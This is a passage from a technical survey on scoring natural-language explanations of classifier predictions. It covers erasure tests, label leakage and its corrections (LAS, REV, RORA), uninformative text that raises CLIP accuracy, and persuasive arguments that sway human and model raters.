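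The insertion test from Petsiuk and colleagues only restores the image's own pixels, though its name can suggest that it adds an explanation. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes a software toolkit with a similar test, called Monotonicity. It starts from an uninformative input, restores the features that count in favour of the class from least to most important, and checks that the probability keeps rising. For the review, the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.731 with "Spielberg" and then to 0.924 with "wonderful". The review passes, but the step sizes are misleading. "Wonderful" has the larger weight but adds only 0.193, compared with 0.231 for "Spielberg", because it is restored second, where the curve is flatter.

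Explanations about something missing are harder to test. Arya and colleagues' toolkit includes a method that looks for "pertinent negatives", the smallest additions that would change the predicted class. Suppose the review classifier also gave "boring" a weight of −3.0. "The review does not call the film boring" would be a correct explanation, since adding "boring" to the sentence would lower the probability of "positive" to 0.378 and reverse the prediction. Deletion cannot test this claim. Appending the explanation produces a misleading gain of −0.547, because the classifier counts "boring" and ignores "not". The appropriate test is to add only the missing word.

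Free-text explanations of images are difficult to test by covering the region they describe. Yamauchi and colleagues note that "snake body" and "scaly texture" correspond to nearly the same pixels, and that a relation between several parts of an image may have no region of its own. They instead extend their influence score into an "insertion" test, which moves the classifier's features towards the description in several steps, and a "deletion" test, which moves them away from it. They keep the steps small relative to the size of the features, so that the features stay close to those of ordinary images.

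This makes a kind of deletion possible for free text, but the confidence still saturates. Yamauchi and colleagues measure the class's lead over its closest rival and convert it into a confidence between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, the same curve used for log-odds. If the final layer is linear and the closest rival stays the same, equal steps toward and away from the description change the lead by the same amount. For the predicted class, the step away then changes the confidence more.

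### Interactions and redundant evidence

When features interact, adding and deleting can disagree even in log-odds. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* gives a lending example in which a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. For an applicant with both, replacing either factor with an approved applicant's value lowers the log-odds by 4. Replacing both also lowers them by 4, so the separate effects add up to twice the combined effect. For an applicant with only a short history, adding heavy use raises the log-odds by 4, although heavy use cannot explain the original score.

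Dividing the joint effect equally gives each of the two interacting factors a contribution of 2. If missed payments contribute 3 and recent credit applications 2.5, a letter listing only the two largest contributions would omit both, even though correcting either would help the applicant most. The best way to divide a joint effect therefore depends partly on what the explanation is for.

Redundant evidence causes the opposite problem, as in Carton and colleagues' example of a Wikipedia comment containing two insults. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) uses the logical expression "1 OR 1", which is true if at least one value is 1. Hiding either 1 leaves the answer certain, so each has a comprehensiveness of zero. Appending a third 1 would also change nothing. Hiding both reduces the probability of "true" to 0.75, if 0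 and 1 are equally likely. Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead use Shapley values, which give each 1 a contribution of one eighth.

Saturation can look like redundancy. If the review said "a wonderful, wonderful cast", deleting one "wonderful" would lower the probability by 0.058, and deleting both would lower it by 0.251, more than four times as much. In log-odds the two falls are 1.5 and 3.0, so the second copy is not redundant. The values in "1 OR 1", by contrast, are redundant on any scale, so checking the log-odds quickly separates the two cases in an additive model.

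### Unusual inputs

Word order and grammar have no effect on the word-count classifier, but they can affect a neural network. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, point out that keeping only a highlight often leaves an ungrammatical fragment. In one of their examples, "the greatest family-oriented" gets a higher probability of positive sentiment than the full sentence, so its sufficiency is negative. In the word-count classifier, this could happen only if the other words had a negative total weight. In a network, the fragment's odd form could also be responsible, and the score does not distinguish the two causes.

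Sufficiency scores for the same fragments also vary by model. Across six datasets, they were generally positive for BERT and negative overall for the newer ModernBERT. Kamp and colleagues suggest that the models may respond differently to missing context, and they prefer to interpret sufficiency as a measure of the context's effect. Sufficiency also did not predict whether training a classifier to attend to human highlights would improve its performance. They did not append the highlights to the input, but the result is a reason for caution about using an erasure score to predict how much an explanation will help.

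Appending an explanation has the advantage of leaving the original input intact, but the combined text can be as unfamiliar to the classifier as text with words deleted. Film reviews, for example, rarely end with an explanation of their own sentiment. This unfamiliarity may be why, in Yao and colleagues' tests on e-SNLI, human explanations hurt classifiers that had not been trained with explanations but helped those that had. Retraining the classifier on the combined text would produce a different model, as it does in erasure tests, so a frozen classifier needs a control instead. Deletion tests use random highlights as the control, and the equivalent for appended text is placebo text, which matches the explanation in length or form but gives no reason for the label.

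### Wrong predictions

Deleting an explanation and adding it can give scores of opposite sign when the classifier is wrong. Suppose a classifier gives "dull" no weight and reads the negative review "Spielberg directs a dull cast". It predicts "positive" with a probability of 0.731, entirely because of "Spielberg". Deleting the name lowers this probability to 0.5, so the name gets a comprehensiveness score of 0.231 for causing the mistake. Appending the name to the review lowers the probability of the correct label, "negative", from 0.269 to 0.119, so its confidence gain is −0.150.

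*Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020) reports a classifier that labelled "Really good movie" negative because the negative weight of "movie" outweighed the small positive weight of "good". Highlighting "good" would have given a positive confidence gain, while highlighting "movie", the word responsible for the error, would have given a negative one.

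Scoring the predicted class instead of the correct label would change the score for "Spielberg" from −0.150 to +0.150, in agreement with the deletion test. But appending "award-winning" to the same review would then score +0.222, so a word that was not in the classifier's original input would still score higher than "Spielberg".

The table compares the three scores, with the results for both reviews.

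| | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Confidence gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the input | Delete the highlight | Delete everything else | Append the explanation |
| Class scored | Predicted | Predicted | True |
| Question | Did the prediction depend on these words? | Can these words support the prediction alone? | Does this text move the model towards the true class? |
| "wonderful", positive review | 0.193 | 0.107 | 0.058 |
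| "Spielberg", positive review | 0.107 | 0.193 | 0.047 |
| "award-winning", positive review | Does not apply | Does not apply | 0.065 |
| "Spielberg", negative review | 0.231 | 0 | −0.150 |
| What can make the input unusual | Gaps in the text | Isolated fragments | Unfamiliar added text |

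## Explanations that give away the label

The explanation "The answer is contradiction" gives no reason for the label of the race-dog pair, but a reader model that relied on it would raise its probability for contradiction from 0.70 to nearly 1. That gain of almost 0.30 is close to the maximum possible, and larger than the 0.20 gain from the sentence about race tracks and yards, which does give a reason. Researchers call this problem label leakage. An explanation leaks the label when it states or paraphrases the answer, so that a reader can copy the answer without reasoning.

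### What a bare answer scores

*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of general knowledge to answer, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human explanations are lists of relevant facts. The researchers trained one T5 reader on the questions alone and others on the questions plus different kinds of added text, then computed the average gain in log-probability for the true answer. This is the confidence gain with no correction for leakage. The last column of the table converts each gain into the probability a reader starting at 0.50 would reach.

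| Added text | Example | Gain in log-probability | Probability reached from 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human facts | "Horses are bigger than people. People can ride horses." | 0.121 | 0.56 |
| Question and answer joined in a sentence | "Chuck Norris could ride a horse." | 0.505 | 0.83 |
| Answer alone | "The answer is True." | 0.673 | 0.98 |
| Human facts, then the answer | The facts above, then "The answer is True." | 0.673 | 0.98 |

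A reader that starts undecided between two answers can gain at most ln 2, or 0.693. The bare answer achieves 97 percent of that maximum, and the human facts achieve 17 percent. An undecided start is a fair assumption here because the bare answer raised accuracy by 40.6 percentage points in the same experiment, so the reader was right at most 59.4 percent of the time without explanations.

The last two rows are identical to three decimal places. Once the text contains the answer, adding the facts has no measurable effect, so an explanation that gives reasons before its conclusion scores the same as one that only states the conclusion. Training makes the copying nearly perfect, because the reader learns that the final sentence is always right. The joined sentence never uses the words "True" or "False", but a reader can probably recover most of the answer from whether it contains a negation.

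Ordinary model output can leak the label in the same way. GPT-4 wrote its explanations after receiving the correct answers, and they scored 0.501, slightly less than the joined sentences. One lists facts about baseball teams and the Great Wall of China and ends with "The answer: yes."

### Grouping explanations by whether they leak

Hase and colleagues designed leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) to reduce the influence of leaks. An observer, a T5 model, predicts the class that the explained model outputs. LAS counts the observer's correct predictions instead of comparing probabilities.

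The observer makes three predictions for each example, one from the input and the explanation, one from the input alone, and one from the explanation alone. If the explanation alone is enough for a correct prediction, Hase and colleagues count it as leaking. The score is then

effect = correct(input and explanation) − correct(input alone)

LAS₀ = average effect among the explanations that do not leak

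LAS₁ = average effect among the explanations that leak

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

where "correct" is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. A single observer makes all three predictions, so its training sometimes leaves out the input or the explanation at random. Without this step, observers relied too heavily on the explanations and did badly when they had only the input, which would have inflated the effect.

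LAS gives the leaking and non-leaking groups equal weight, so a large leaking group can't dominate the score. Suppose 900 of 1,000 explanations leak the label and raise the observer's accuracy by 20 points, while the other 100 lower it by 10. The average effect across all 1,000 explanations is 17 points, but LAS is 5.

The main experiment used SNLI and CommonsenseQA, the source of the questions in CoS-E. Hase and colleagues compared human explanations with those from four systems. Some systems explained a particular label, which the researchers call rationalizing, and others wrote an explanation without being given a label, which they call reasoning. For the human explanations, the observer had to predict the label the person was explaining. The table gives LAS in percentage points.

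| Source of the explanations | Label the writer was given | SNLI | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | The correct label | 4.31 | 14.73 |
| Separate networks | Each possible label in turn | 6.74 | 10.32 |
| One shared network | The predicted label | 4.34 | −1.31 |
| Separate networks | None | 0.55 | 3.76 |
| One shared network | None | −15.83 | −7.07 |

By the observer's test, about 97 percent of the human explanations for SNLI leaked the label, as did about 85 percent of those for CommonsenseQA. The roughly 300 of 9,824 SNLI test explanations that did not leak count for half of the human score of 4.31, which probably contributes to its instability. The score was 1.68 and 5.34 in two further training runs, and with RoBERTa as the observer it was −1.09, with a margin of error of 2.69. The CommonsenseQA score was steadier, ranging from 14.73 to 16.16 over three runs.

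Three of the researchers checked the observer, T5, by doing the same task themselves on 600 examples. In 78 percent of cases, they agreed with T5 about whether the explanation leaked the label. Most disagreements were over leaks that the researchers noticed and T5 missed. Human and T5 measurements of an explanation's effect on individual examples matched more weakly, with a correlation of 0.29.

Crowd workers also rated explanations from 1 to 5 for how well they supported the answer. LAS did not predict these ratings. The best predictor was whether the observer could guess the label from the explanation alone. Explanations that leaked the label averaged 3.21 on SNLI and 2.58 on CommonsenseQA, compared with 3.02 and 2.44 for the rest. The differences are small, but they mean that human ratings do not protect against leakage.

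LAS gives leaking explanations less weight but still credits them. If the 900 leaking explanations in the example above contained only the label, and the other 100 had no effect, LAS would still be 10. The same weakness appears in the StrategyQA results, where Jiang and colleagues obtained a LAS of 0.131 (13.1 points) for the joined sentences and only 0.024 (2.4 points) for the human facts.

When every explanation leaks, LAS₀ is an average over an empty group, so LAS is undefined. This happened on StrategyQA for both kinds of text that contained "The answer is". On ECQA, the set of longer commonsense explanations, the bare answer had a LAS of 0.506, higher than the human explanations' 0.365.

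The test for leakage is also crude. With three classes, an observer that learned nothing from the explanations would still guess a third of the labels correctly, and LAS would count the explanations for those labels as leaking. Hase and colleagues partly addressed this by sorting explanations into as many as 100 groups according to the observer's calibrated probability, which usually changed the scores by less than a point.

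### Comparing the explanation with a sentence that contains the answer

In REV, Chen and colleagues wanted to measure what an explanation adds beyond the question and the answer, so they put the answer into the baseline. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?", the baseline is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." For natural language inference, it is a paraphrase of "the premise implies the hypothesis", or of the equivalent for the other two labels.

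They trained two T5 readers to output the label. One received only the baseline sentence b, and the other received b and the explanation r:

REV = ln p(label | r, b) − ln p(label | b)

An explanation that only repeats the baseline should score about zero, and one that supports a different answer should score below zero. A positive score is supposed to mean that the explanation contains new information that supports the label. REV is an estimate of V-information, with b in place of the input.

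Chen and colleagues used REV to score 250 knowledge-base sentences that mentioned the correct answer but did not explain it. These averaged 0.26, while the human explanations for the same questions averaged 1.14. For a question about how dogs communicate, the sentence "Bark is covering" scored −4.37. REV was less successful with "Driveways are located in cars", which scored 0.43 as an explanation of where to park near a house, close to the human explanation's 0.48.

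The formula can use any label that the explanation supports, including a wrong one. Chen and colleagues used REV to score chains of thought from two large language models, GPT-3 and LaMDA, on commonsense questions. The average scores were similar, at 0.92 for GPT-3 and 0.99 for LaMDA, although GPT-3 was right 77 percent of the time and LaMDA only 59 percent. This limitation is by design, because REV is meant to be read alongside accuracy.

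A more serious problem is that a reader may be able to get the label from the baseline, which leaves little for any explanation to add. The human explanations in e-SNLI averaged only 0.08, compared with 0.79 for ECQA. The baseline for an entailment pair already states that the premise implies the hypothesis, so even an excellent explanation could not have scored highly. Chen and colleagues blame the e-SNLI explanations, many of which follow a template such as "A implies B", and that is probably part of the reason too.

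On StrategyQA, the human facts got a REV of −0.038 and "The answer is True" got 0.147, so the correction failed on text it should have penalised. Before correction, the joined sentence used as the baseline gained 0.505 and the bare answer gained 0.673. The difference of 0.168 is close to the bare answer's REV, which seems to have measured how much more bluntly that answer stated what the baseline already implied.

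REV's readers also never receive the question, so Jiang and colleagues found that an explanation that only restated it scored 0.436. A reader with both the question about mushrooms and the baseline sentence can find the answer by comparing them, because the answer is the only part of the sentence that isn't in the question. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the question is what is likely to happen if you do housework all day, and the correct answer is "get tired". An explanation that did little more than restate the question and mention getting tired scored 1.36, well above the average for human explanations.

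### Training a reader to ignore the leak

Jiang and colleagues keep the ordinary baseline (the question without an explanation) and try to stop the classifier from using words that leak the label. Their method, RORA, has three stages.

Jiang and colleagues first train a small, simple model to predict the label from the explanation alone. Such a model should be too weak to follow reasoning, so it will depend on obvious cues. They then use integrated gradients to score each word's importance to the model's predictions, average each word's scores over the whole dataset, and mark the words above a threshold as possible leaks.

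In the second stage, a T5 model rewrites only the marked words. It receives a label, the question and the explanation with those words removed, and fills the gaps to suit the label. The researchers run it once for each possible label, which produces one copy of the dataset per label. In one copy, the explanations end with "The answer is True" whatever the correct answer is, and in another they end with "The answer is False". The correct labels stay the same, so the final word no longer predicts them. If the first stage marked a harmless word by mistake, the T5 model usually puts the same word back, because the word does not depend on the label.

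Finally, the researchers train the reader on all the copies with a method called invariant risk minimisation:

loss = Σ [ L + λ × (slope of L with respect to w)² ]

The sum runs over the copies, L is the ordinary prediction loss on a copy, and w is a multiplier on the reader's output. The slope is taken at w = 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty (10 in the main experiments). The penalty is large when the reader could lower its loss on some copy by making all its predictions stronger or weaker. Unlike a reader that relied on the facts, a reader that relied on the word "True" would incur the penalty, because the word is often wrong in the copies and the reader would be overconfident on every one.

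RORA trains a reader to disregard certain words, then restores the original explanations and averages the reader's log-probability of the true class. The score is this average minus the average from a reader trained without explanations, so it is still a gain in confidence.

Jiang and colleagues found that readers could exploit the gaps left by deleting the leaking words, though deletion would be easier. In "He [gap] eat meat", for example, the form of the verb suggests that the missing words were "does not". Training a reader on intact and gapped copies together doesn't solve the problem either. They prove this with a small example in which the best reader is certain when the label word is present and 90 percent confident when it is missing. That reader is optimal on both copies but still gives leaking explanations a better score.

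The table shows the scores of all three methods on StrategyQA. The second-to-last column uses DeBERTa, a larger model, instead of T5 as RORA's reader. Crowd workers rated only the model-written explanations, on a scale from −1 to 3.

| Text | LAS | REV | RORA with T5 | RORA with DeBERTa | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human facts | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 | 0.381 | |
| Human facts, then the answer | Undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 | 0.348 | |
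| Joined sentence | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 | 0.026 | |
| Answer alone | Undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 | 0.024 | |
| GPT-4 | 0.161 | −0.066 | 0.283 | 0.474 | 2.69 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.215 | −0.083 | 0.253 | 0.459 | 2.32 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.084 | −0.035 | 0.100 | 0.232 | 1.16 |
| Flan-T5 Large | 0.027 | −0.013 | 0.061 | 0.132 | 0.39 |

Of the three, only RORA puts the first four rows in a sensible order. Adding the answer to the human facts hardly changes their score, and both versions score well above the bare answer and the joined sentence. That gap is large with DeBERTa but modest with T5, and the test set has only 229 questions. The score of the human facts also differs threefold between the two readers, so RORA scores from different readers are not comparable.

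The agreement with human ratings is weaker evidence than it looks. RORA ranks the four models in the same order as the crowd workers did, but so does the uncorrected gain (0.501, 0.412, 0.155 and 0.102). In addition, the workers rated how much information an explanation added beyond the question and answer, which is close to what RORA is designed to measure. For individual explanations, RORA's correlation with the ratings was 0.36, which is higher than REV's 0.05 but still weak.

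RORA identifies leaking words by their statistical association with the label, but some of those words may be part of the reason. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* points out that explanations of the form "A is not a B" strongly suggest contradiction. The word "not" would therefore be a likely target in "A race track is not usually in someone's yard". If RORA changed it, the reader would train on "A race track is usually in someone's yard" as an explanation for contradiction, and would learn to ignore "not", even though the argument depends on it.

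RORA can also make the opposite mistake and miss a leak. In ECQA, one question asks which town is known for disco, and the human explanation includes the sentence "The town Rio de Janeiro is known for disco." It then rules out the other four options. Explanations like this raised the reader's accuracy by 42.5 points, almost as much as the 43.2 points from a bare answer. RORA still gave them 1.30, out of a maximum of about 1.61 for a reader that starts undecided among five options. The reasons they contain may account for much of that score, but the joined sentences still scored 0.325, so RORA did not remove every leak. Answers in ECQA change from question to question, so no single word gives them away across the dataset.

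The settings control this trade-off. When Jiang and colleagues lowered the threshold for marking words from 0.1 to 0.01, the DeBERTa score of the joined sentences fell to about zero. Raising λ from 1 to 20 made the human facts score about the same with and without the answer. But when λ was above 100, all the scores declined towards zero because the reader was no longer using the reasons or the leaks. The useful range was fairly wide on StrategyQA. On a new dataset, a researcher could look for it by adding bare answers to the human explanations and checking that the score stays about the same.

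### Writers who know the answer

Stating the answer in an explanation leaks the true class only if the writer has access to it. Suppose a model is right 60 percent of the time and ends each explanation with its own prediction. A reader trained on these explanations learns that the final sentence is wrong 40 percent of the time, and a reader that can already make the same predictions gains nothing from it. Leakage threatens the confidence gain mainly when people explain a known label or when a model has the correct answer in its prompt. If the score uses the predicted class instead, any explanation the model writes after making its prediction can leak that class.

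The LAS results fit this account. On SNLI, the shared network's explanations let the observer predict its output 99.97 percent of the time when the network was given the predicted label, and 93.72 percent when it was not.

Chen and colleagues compared explanations written with and without access to the correct label. One T5 model was given the correct answer and explained it, another predicted an answer and then explained it, and a third wrote an explanation before predicting. On ECQA, their average REV scores were 0.78, 0.58 and 0.56. Human explanations, also written for the correct answer, scored 0.79. Crowd workers ranked the four sources in the same order. Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because having the answer also makes it easier to pick relevant facts. But comparing two systems is unfair if only one of them was given the answer.

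Showing a model the correct answer can also make its reasoning less useful for training another model. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares chains of thought that a model wrote for the same problems with the correct answer either shown or hidden. The researchers kept only the chains that ended correctly and trained one student model on each kind. The student trained on the answer-shown chains was less accurate. Those chains were also shorter, but the researchers ruled out length as the cause by cutting the other chains to the same length.

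Some datasets of explanations contain signs that the writer was given the label. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) searched machine-written explanations for phrases such as "supports the given label" and rewrote by hand those that reasoned backwards from the label. This removes the most obvious traces, but the writer still had the label when choosing every other sentence.

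### Explanations that state their conclusion

An explanation can leak the label and still be good, as Hase and colleagues stress. People normally end an argument by stating its conclusion, and the high leakage rates for human explanations suggest that penalising every leak would penalise most good explanations.

An explanation can also give away the label without stating it. "The dog is on a race track, and nobody has a race track in his yard" doesn't contain the word "contradiction", but anyone who reads it alongside the hypothesis can work out the label. Many complete explanations do this because they are meant to make the answer follow. The leakage test in LAS checks only whether an observer can predict the label from the explanation alone, so it can group a clear argument with an explanation that only states the label.

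Comparing the scores of human-written facts with and without "The answer is True" is a better test of a correction than scoring the bare answer, because a correction could give the bare answer zero by giving zero to all text that contains a conclusion. A good explanation should get the same score whether or not the writer adds the conclusion, and RORA comes close to this on StrategyQA.

*Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* avoids the problem by never showing the explanation to a reader. It uses the explanation to rewrite the hypothesis, then checks the explained model's answer to the new pair. In the race dog example, the explanation "A track is not a yard" would change the hypothesis to "A white race dog runs around his track". If the model predicted contradiction because a track and a yard are different places, it should now predict entailment.

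Stating the label in the explanation does not help on this test. However, a classifier that predicts contradiction whenever the input contains the word "yard" might also change its answer because the word is gone, and so pass for the wrong reason. The method also depends on extracting a simple logical relation from the explanation, and Jiang and colleagues object that free-text explanations for most other tasks are too complex for that.

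### Long chains of thought and hidden class names

Recent language models write long chains of thought, which allow a simpler correction: researchers can score only the text before the answer first appears. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) used this correction in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* to check a score for 12 reasoning models. They gave two small models progressively longer portions of each chain and measured how often the small models then answered correctly. The score is their average accuracy across all portions, so a chain that states the answer early has an advantage.

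The ranking of the 12 models stayed similar when every portion that already contained the answer was left out. The rank correlation with the original ranking averaged 0.839, where 1 means an identical order, but was as low as 0.608 in one comparison. This is reassuring about the ranking, but we still don't know how much of each model's score came from leakage, because all the scores could fall without changing the order.

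Roytburg and colleagues also scored how evenly the small models' first correct answers were spread along a chain. If the answer appears in the first sentence, the small models all succeed at about the same point, and the score is low. A chain whose decisive step comes only at the end scores low for the same reason.

The first appearance of an answer is easier to find in some tasks than in others. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) studies what happens when one model continues another's reasoning. For problems from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers, it describes a simple search for the correct number anywhere in the chain of reasoning. This search could also match an intermediate result that happens to equal the answer. For multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles, the paper uses a language model as a judge, because a chain can paraphrase the answer. The puzzles'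 solutions fill a grid, and another judge records when each cell becomes known, because a chain can reveal nine-tenths of a solution without stating all of it.

This correction suits text that works towards an answer. It would be of little use for a one-sentence explanation of a known label, which may give away the label from the start.

Another idea is to hide the names of the classes. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, using language models as observers. Each observer received 20 texts with an explained model's predictions, sometimes with explanations, then predicted the model's output for 20 new texts without explanations. When the real class names were visible, observers could do well by classifying the texts themselves. On several datasets, they matched the model more than 70 percent of the time with no examples or explanations.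 The model had misclassified half of the texts, so an observer that always gave the correct label would have matched it only 50 percent of the time.

To prevent this, the researchers replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0", so that an observer had to learn what each label meant. As a test, they added an uninformative explanation that consisted only of the original class name. It scored higher than every real method because it revealed that Class_0 meant "surgeon". This leak differs slightly from the one in StrategyQA, because it reveals the meaning of a label instead of the answer to a particular question. Hiding class names in the explanations too would not be enough, because synonyms and descriptions could also reveal what the labels mean. The observers were fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and did not reason before answering, so stronger ones may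 make more use of real explanations.

Sun gives the observer only highlights instead of written explanations, reasoning that words already in the input cannot add information. This prevents the explanation from stating the label outright, but the choice of words can still signal it. Hsia and colleagues showed this when they defeated EVAL-X by highlighting the words most typical of the predicted class.

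Poché and colleagues recommend that every comparison using hidden class names include an explanation that only leaks the label. The same check would be easy to run for the confidence gain. A researcher can take "The answer is" followed by the label, and a sentence that joins the question and the answer, and score both with the same reader as the real explanations. On StrategyQA, these two scored 0.673 and 0.505, while the human facts scored 0.121. From those results, a researcher could have seen that the human facts' score did not measure their quality.

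## Phrases that raise confidence without giving a reason

An explanation can raise a reader model's confidence in the true class without stating the label or giving a reason for it. "Award-winning" had this effect on the review classifier because the word had a positive weight. In 2019, researchers found that even a fixed, meaningless phrase could push a text classifier towards a particular class on many different inputs.

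A phrase that always pushes the reader toward the same label has a limited effect on an average score. Suppose a phrase adds 1 to the log-odds of "positive" for every film review, and the reader starts with a probability of 0.70 for each review's true class. The phrase raises that probability to 0.86 for positive reviews and lowers it to 0.46 for negative ones. If the two classes are equally common, the average gain is −0.04. If nine reviews in ten are positive, it is +0.12.

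The phrase could also raise the average on balanced data if the writer used it only for positive reviews and used another phrase for negative ones. The choice of phrase would then encode the class, which is a form of label leakage even though neither phrase mentions the label.

### Random words in descriptions of image classes

Two studies of image classification show how much uninformative text can do. Both used CLIP, a model from 2021 that converts images and texts into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. To classify a photograph, a researcher compares it with a text such as "A photo of a waffle" for each class and picks the class whose text is most similar. In an early refinement, GPT-3 listed features of each class, such as "a round shape" for waffles. Each text then combined the class name with one feature, and the class's score was the average over its n texts:

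score(class, image) = (1/n) × Σ similarity(text, image)

Accuracy rose, apparently because CLIP was detecting the features in the images. *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a method called WaffleCLIP, which replaces the features with random words and characters, such as "foot loud" and "jmhj". The table gives the average percent accuracy on eight datasets.

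| Text added to the class name | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.34 |
| GPT-3's features for the class | 58.56 |
| Random words and characters | 58.57 |
| A random set of GPT-3's features, the same for every class | 58.16 |
| GPT-3's features for a different class | 55.03 |

Random text produced the whole improvement. Roth and colleagues attribute most of it to averaging, which cancels some of the errors in the texts' slightly different estimates of what the class looks like. In a related test on eleven datasets, they scored each class by its most similar text instead of the average. GPT-3's features then gave 54.74 percent, slightly less than the 55.01 percent from class names alone.

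The last row of the table shows that the content of the features affects CLIP, since the wrong features lowered accuracy by 2.3 points compared with no features. Swapping features between classes lowered accuracy by almost 10 points on satellite images but only 0.3 on pet breeds, perhaps because descriptions of different breeds use similar words. GPT-3's features also raised accuracy by 0.7 points when the researchers combined them with random text and a general category such as "food". The features therefore helped, but much less than the original comparison suggested.

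In *If CLIP Could Talk*, Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024) trained a language model, Mistral-7B, to write the class descriptions that best matched each class's images, and then examined what it had written. They tested seven CLIP-like models on six datasets, and the descriptions gave higher accuracy than a standard set of 80 generic texts in 33 of the 42 combinations.

ChatGPT sorted the descriptions by whether they contained any information about the class. "Photo of [class] attracted my attention", for example, contains none. ChatGPT agreed with the researchers on 86.3 percent of 2,100 sampled descriptions. In 10 of the 33 successful combinations, fewer than a quarter of the descriptions were informative, so the gains came almost entirely from uninformative text. For the other 23, the researchers tested the two kinds of description separately. Uninformative descriptions raised accuracy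 considerably in 16 combinations, by between 0.8 and 8.9 points, and informative ones raised it in 19.

The largest of these gains was CLIP's on flower species. Its accuracy was 63.31 percent with the generic texts, 72.19 with uninformative descriptions and 73.77 with informative ones, so the uninformative descriptions produced 85 percent of the improvement that the informative ones did. On bird species, uninformative descriptions lowered CLIP's accuracy from 51.48 to 46.50 percent, while informative ones raised it to 52.88.

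Averaging does not explain every case. Adding "Click to enlarge" to a single text per class raised the accuracy of another model, SigLIP, on dog breeds from 77.23 to 78.24 percent, while CLIP's fell slightly. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues suspect that SigLIP's training data included many captions like this. The experiment was preliminary and used one dataset, but it fits what happened when they trained Mistral to write descriptions that SigLIP would score highly. Mistral's descriptions of Chihuahuas began with facts about the breed and ended as a story about a pet named Huey who had died.

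Both studies are close analogues of the confidence gain, but they changed the descriptions of all the classes, including the wrong ones, instead of adding text to the input, and they measured accuracy instead of the probability of the true class. Averaging over many texts is also not possible when a researcher appends only one explanation. As in these studies, though, a gain from informative text is hard to interpret without knowing the gain from uninformative text in the same format.

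### Removing the class name

Later researchers objected that every text included the class name, which affected the results so strongly that it hid any contribution from the descriptions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that with class names included, its measure of how well descriptions fit the images no longer had a consistent relationship with accuracy.

In one test in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024) gave the class name no weight. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, random descriptions then gave the correct label 0.08 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Descriptions from a language model reached 11.65 percent, and descriptions selected with sample images to best separate similar classes reached 50.10 percent. The last figure is inflated because the method first used the class names to shortlist three classes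 for each image.

Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, found a similar drop in accuracy with a different version of CLIP. Accuracy on ImageNet was 55.3 percent with class names alone, 59.5 percent with names and generated descriptions, and 15.5 percent with descriptions alone. Choosing descriptions from the same pool by how well they matched training images raised accuracy with descriptions alone to 19.4 percent. The descriptions were generated from class names alone, so they could be wrong for the images. For example, strawberries were described as red even for a dataset of colourless sketches.

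These results qualify the earlier ones but don't overturn them. An accuracy of 15.5 percent is far above chance for 1,000 classes, so the descriptions carried information. But they added only about 4 points to the accuracy from class names, and random text could add a similar amount through averaging. An explanation that states its label can also raise the classifier's confidence without giving a reason.

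### Persuasive arguments for wrong answers

Text can also be relevant and coherent, and still move a reader towards a class without giving a good reason. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, took 100 commonsense questions and had GPT-4o argue for and against one correct and one wrong answer to each. People and 17 language models then rated how plausible the answers were, from 1 to 5. The arguments contained no new evidence about the situation. For example, someone arguing that a dropped glass will bounce can point out that it might land on a trampoline.

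The table shows how much an argument for an answer changed that answer's average rating. The questions came from two datasets, CommonsenseQA and SIQA, and those in SIQA are about social situations.

| Raters | SIQA, correct | SIQA, wrong | CommonsenseQA, correct | CommonsenseQA, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.26 | +0.47 | −0.44 | +0.45 |
| OpenAI models | +0.26 | +0.88 | +0.25 | +1.03 |
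| Other models | +0.42 | +0.82 | +0.31 | +0.92 |

Relative to how far their ratings could rise, the language models were about as responsive to arguments for wrong answers as to arguments for correct ones. The arguments raised ratings by 23 to 36 percent of the available room for correct answers and 32 to 37 percent for wrong ones. The raw increases were much larger for wrong answers, mostly because correct answers started at between 3.5 and 4.3 and had little room to rise. Even similar responsiveness to both is a problem for a score that measures how far an argument moves its reader.

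*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 14 models that judged answers to questions about images. The explanation varied while the image, question and proposed answer stayed the same. Without explanations, the models rejected 42.4 percent of wrong answers and 23.3 percent of correct ones. With a short justification for each answer, they rejected 29.7 percent of wrong answers and 12.6 percent of correct ones.

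To separate better judgement from greater willingness to accept, the researchers used two measures from signal detection theory:

discriminability = z(rejection rate for wrong answers) − z(rejection rate for correct answers)

criterion = ½ × [ z(rejection rate for wrong answers) + z(rejection rate for correct answers) ]

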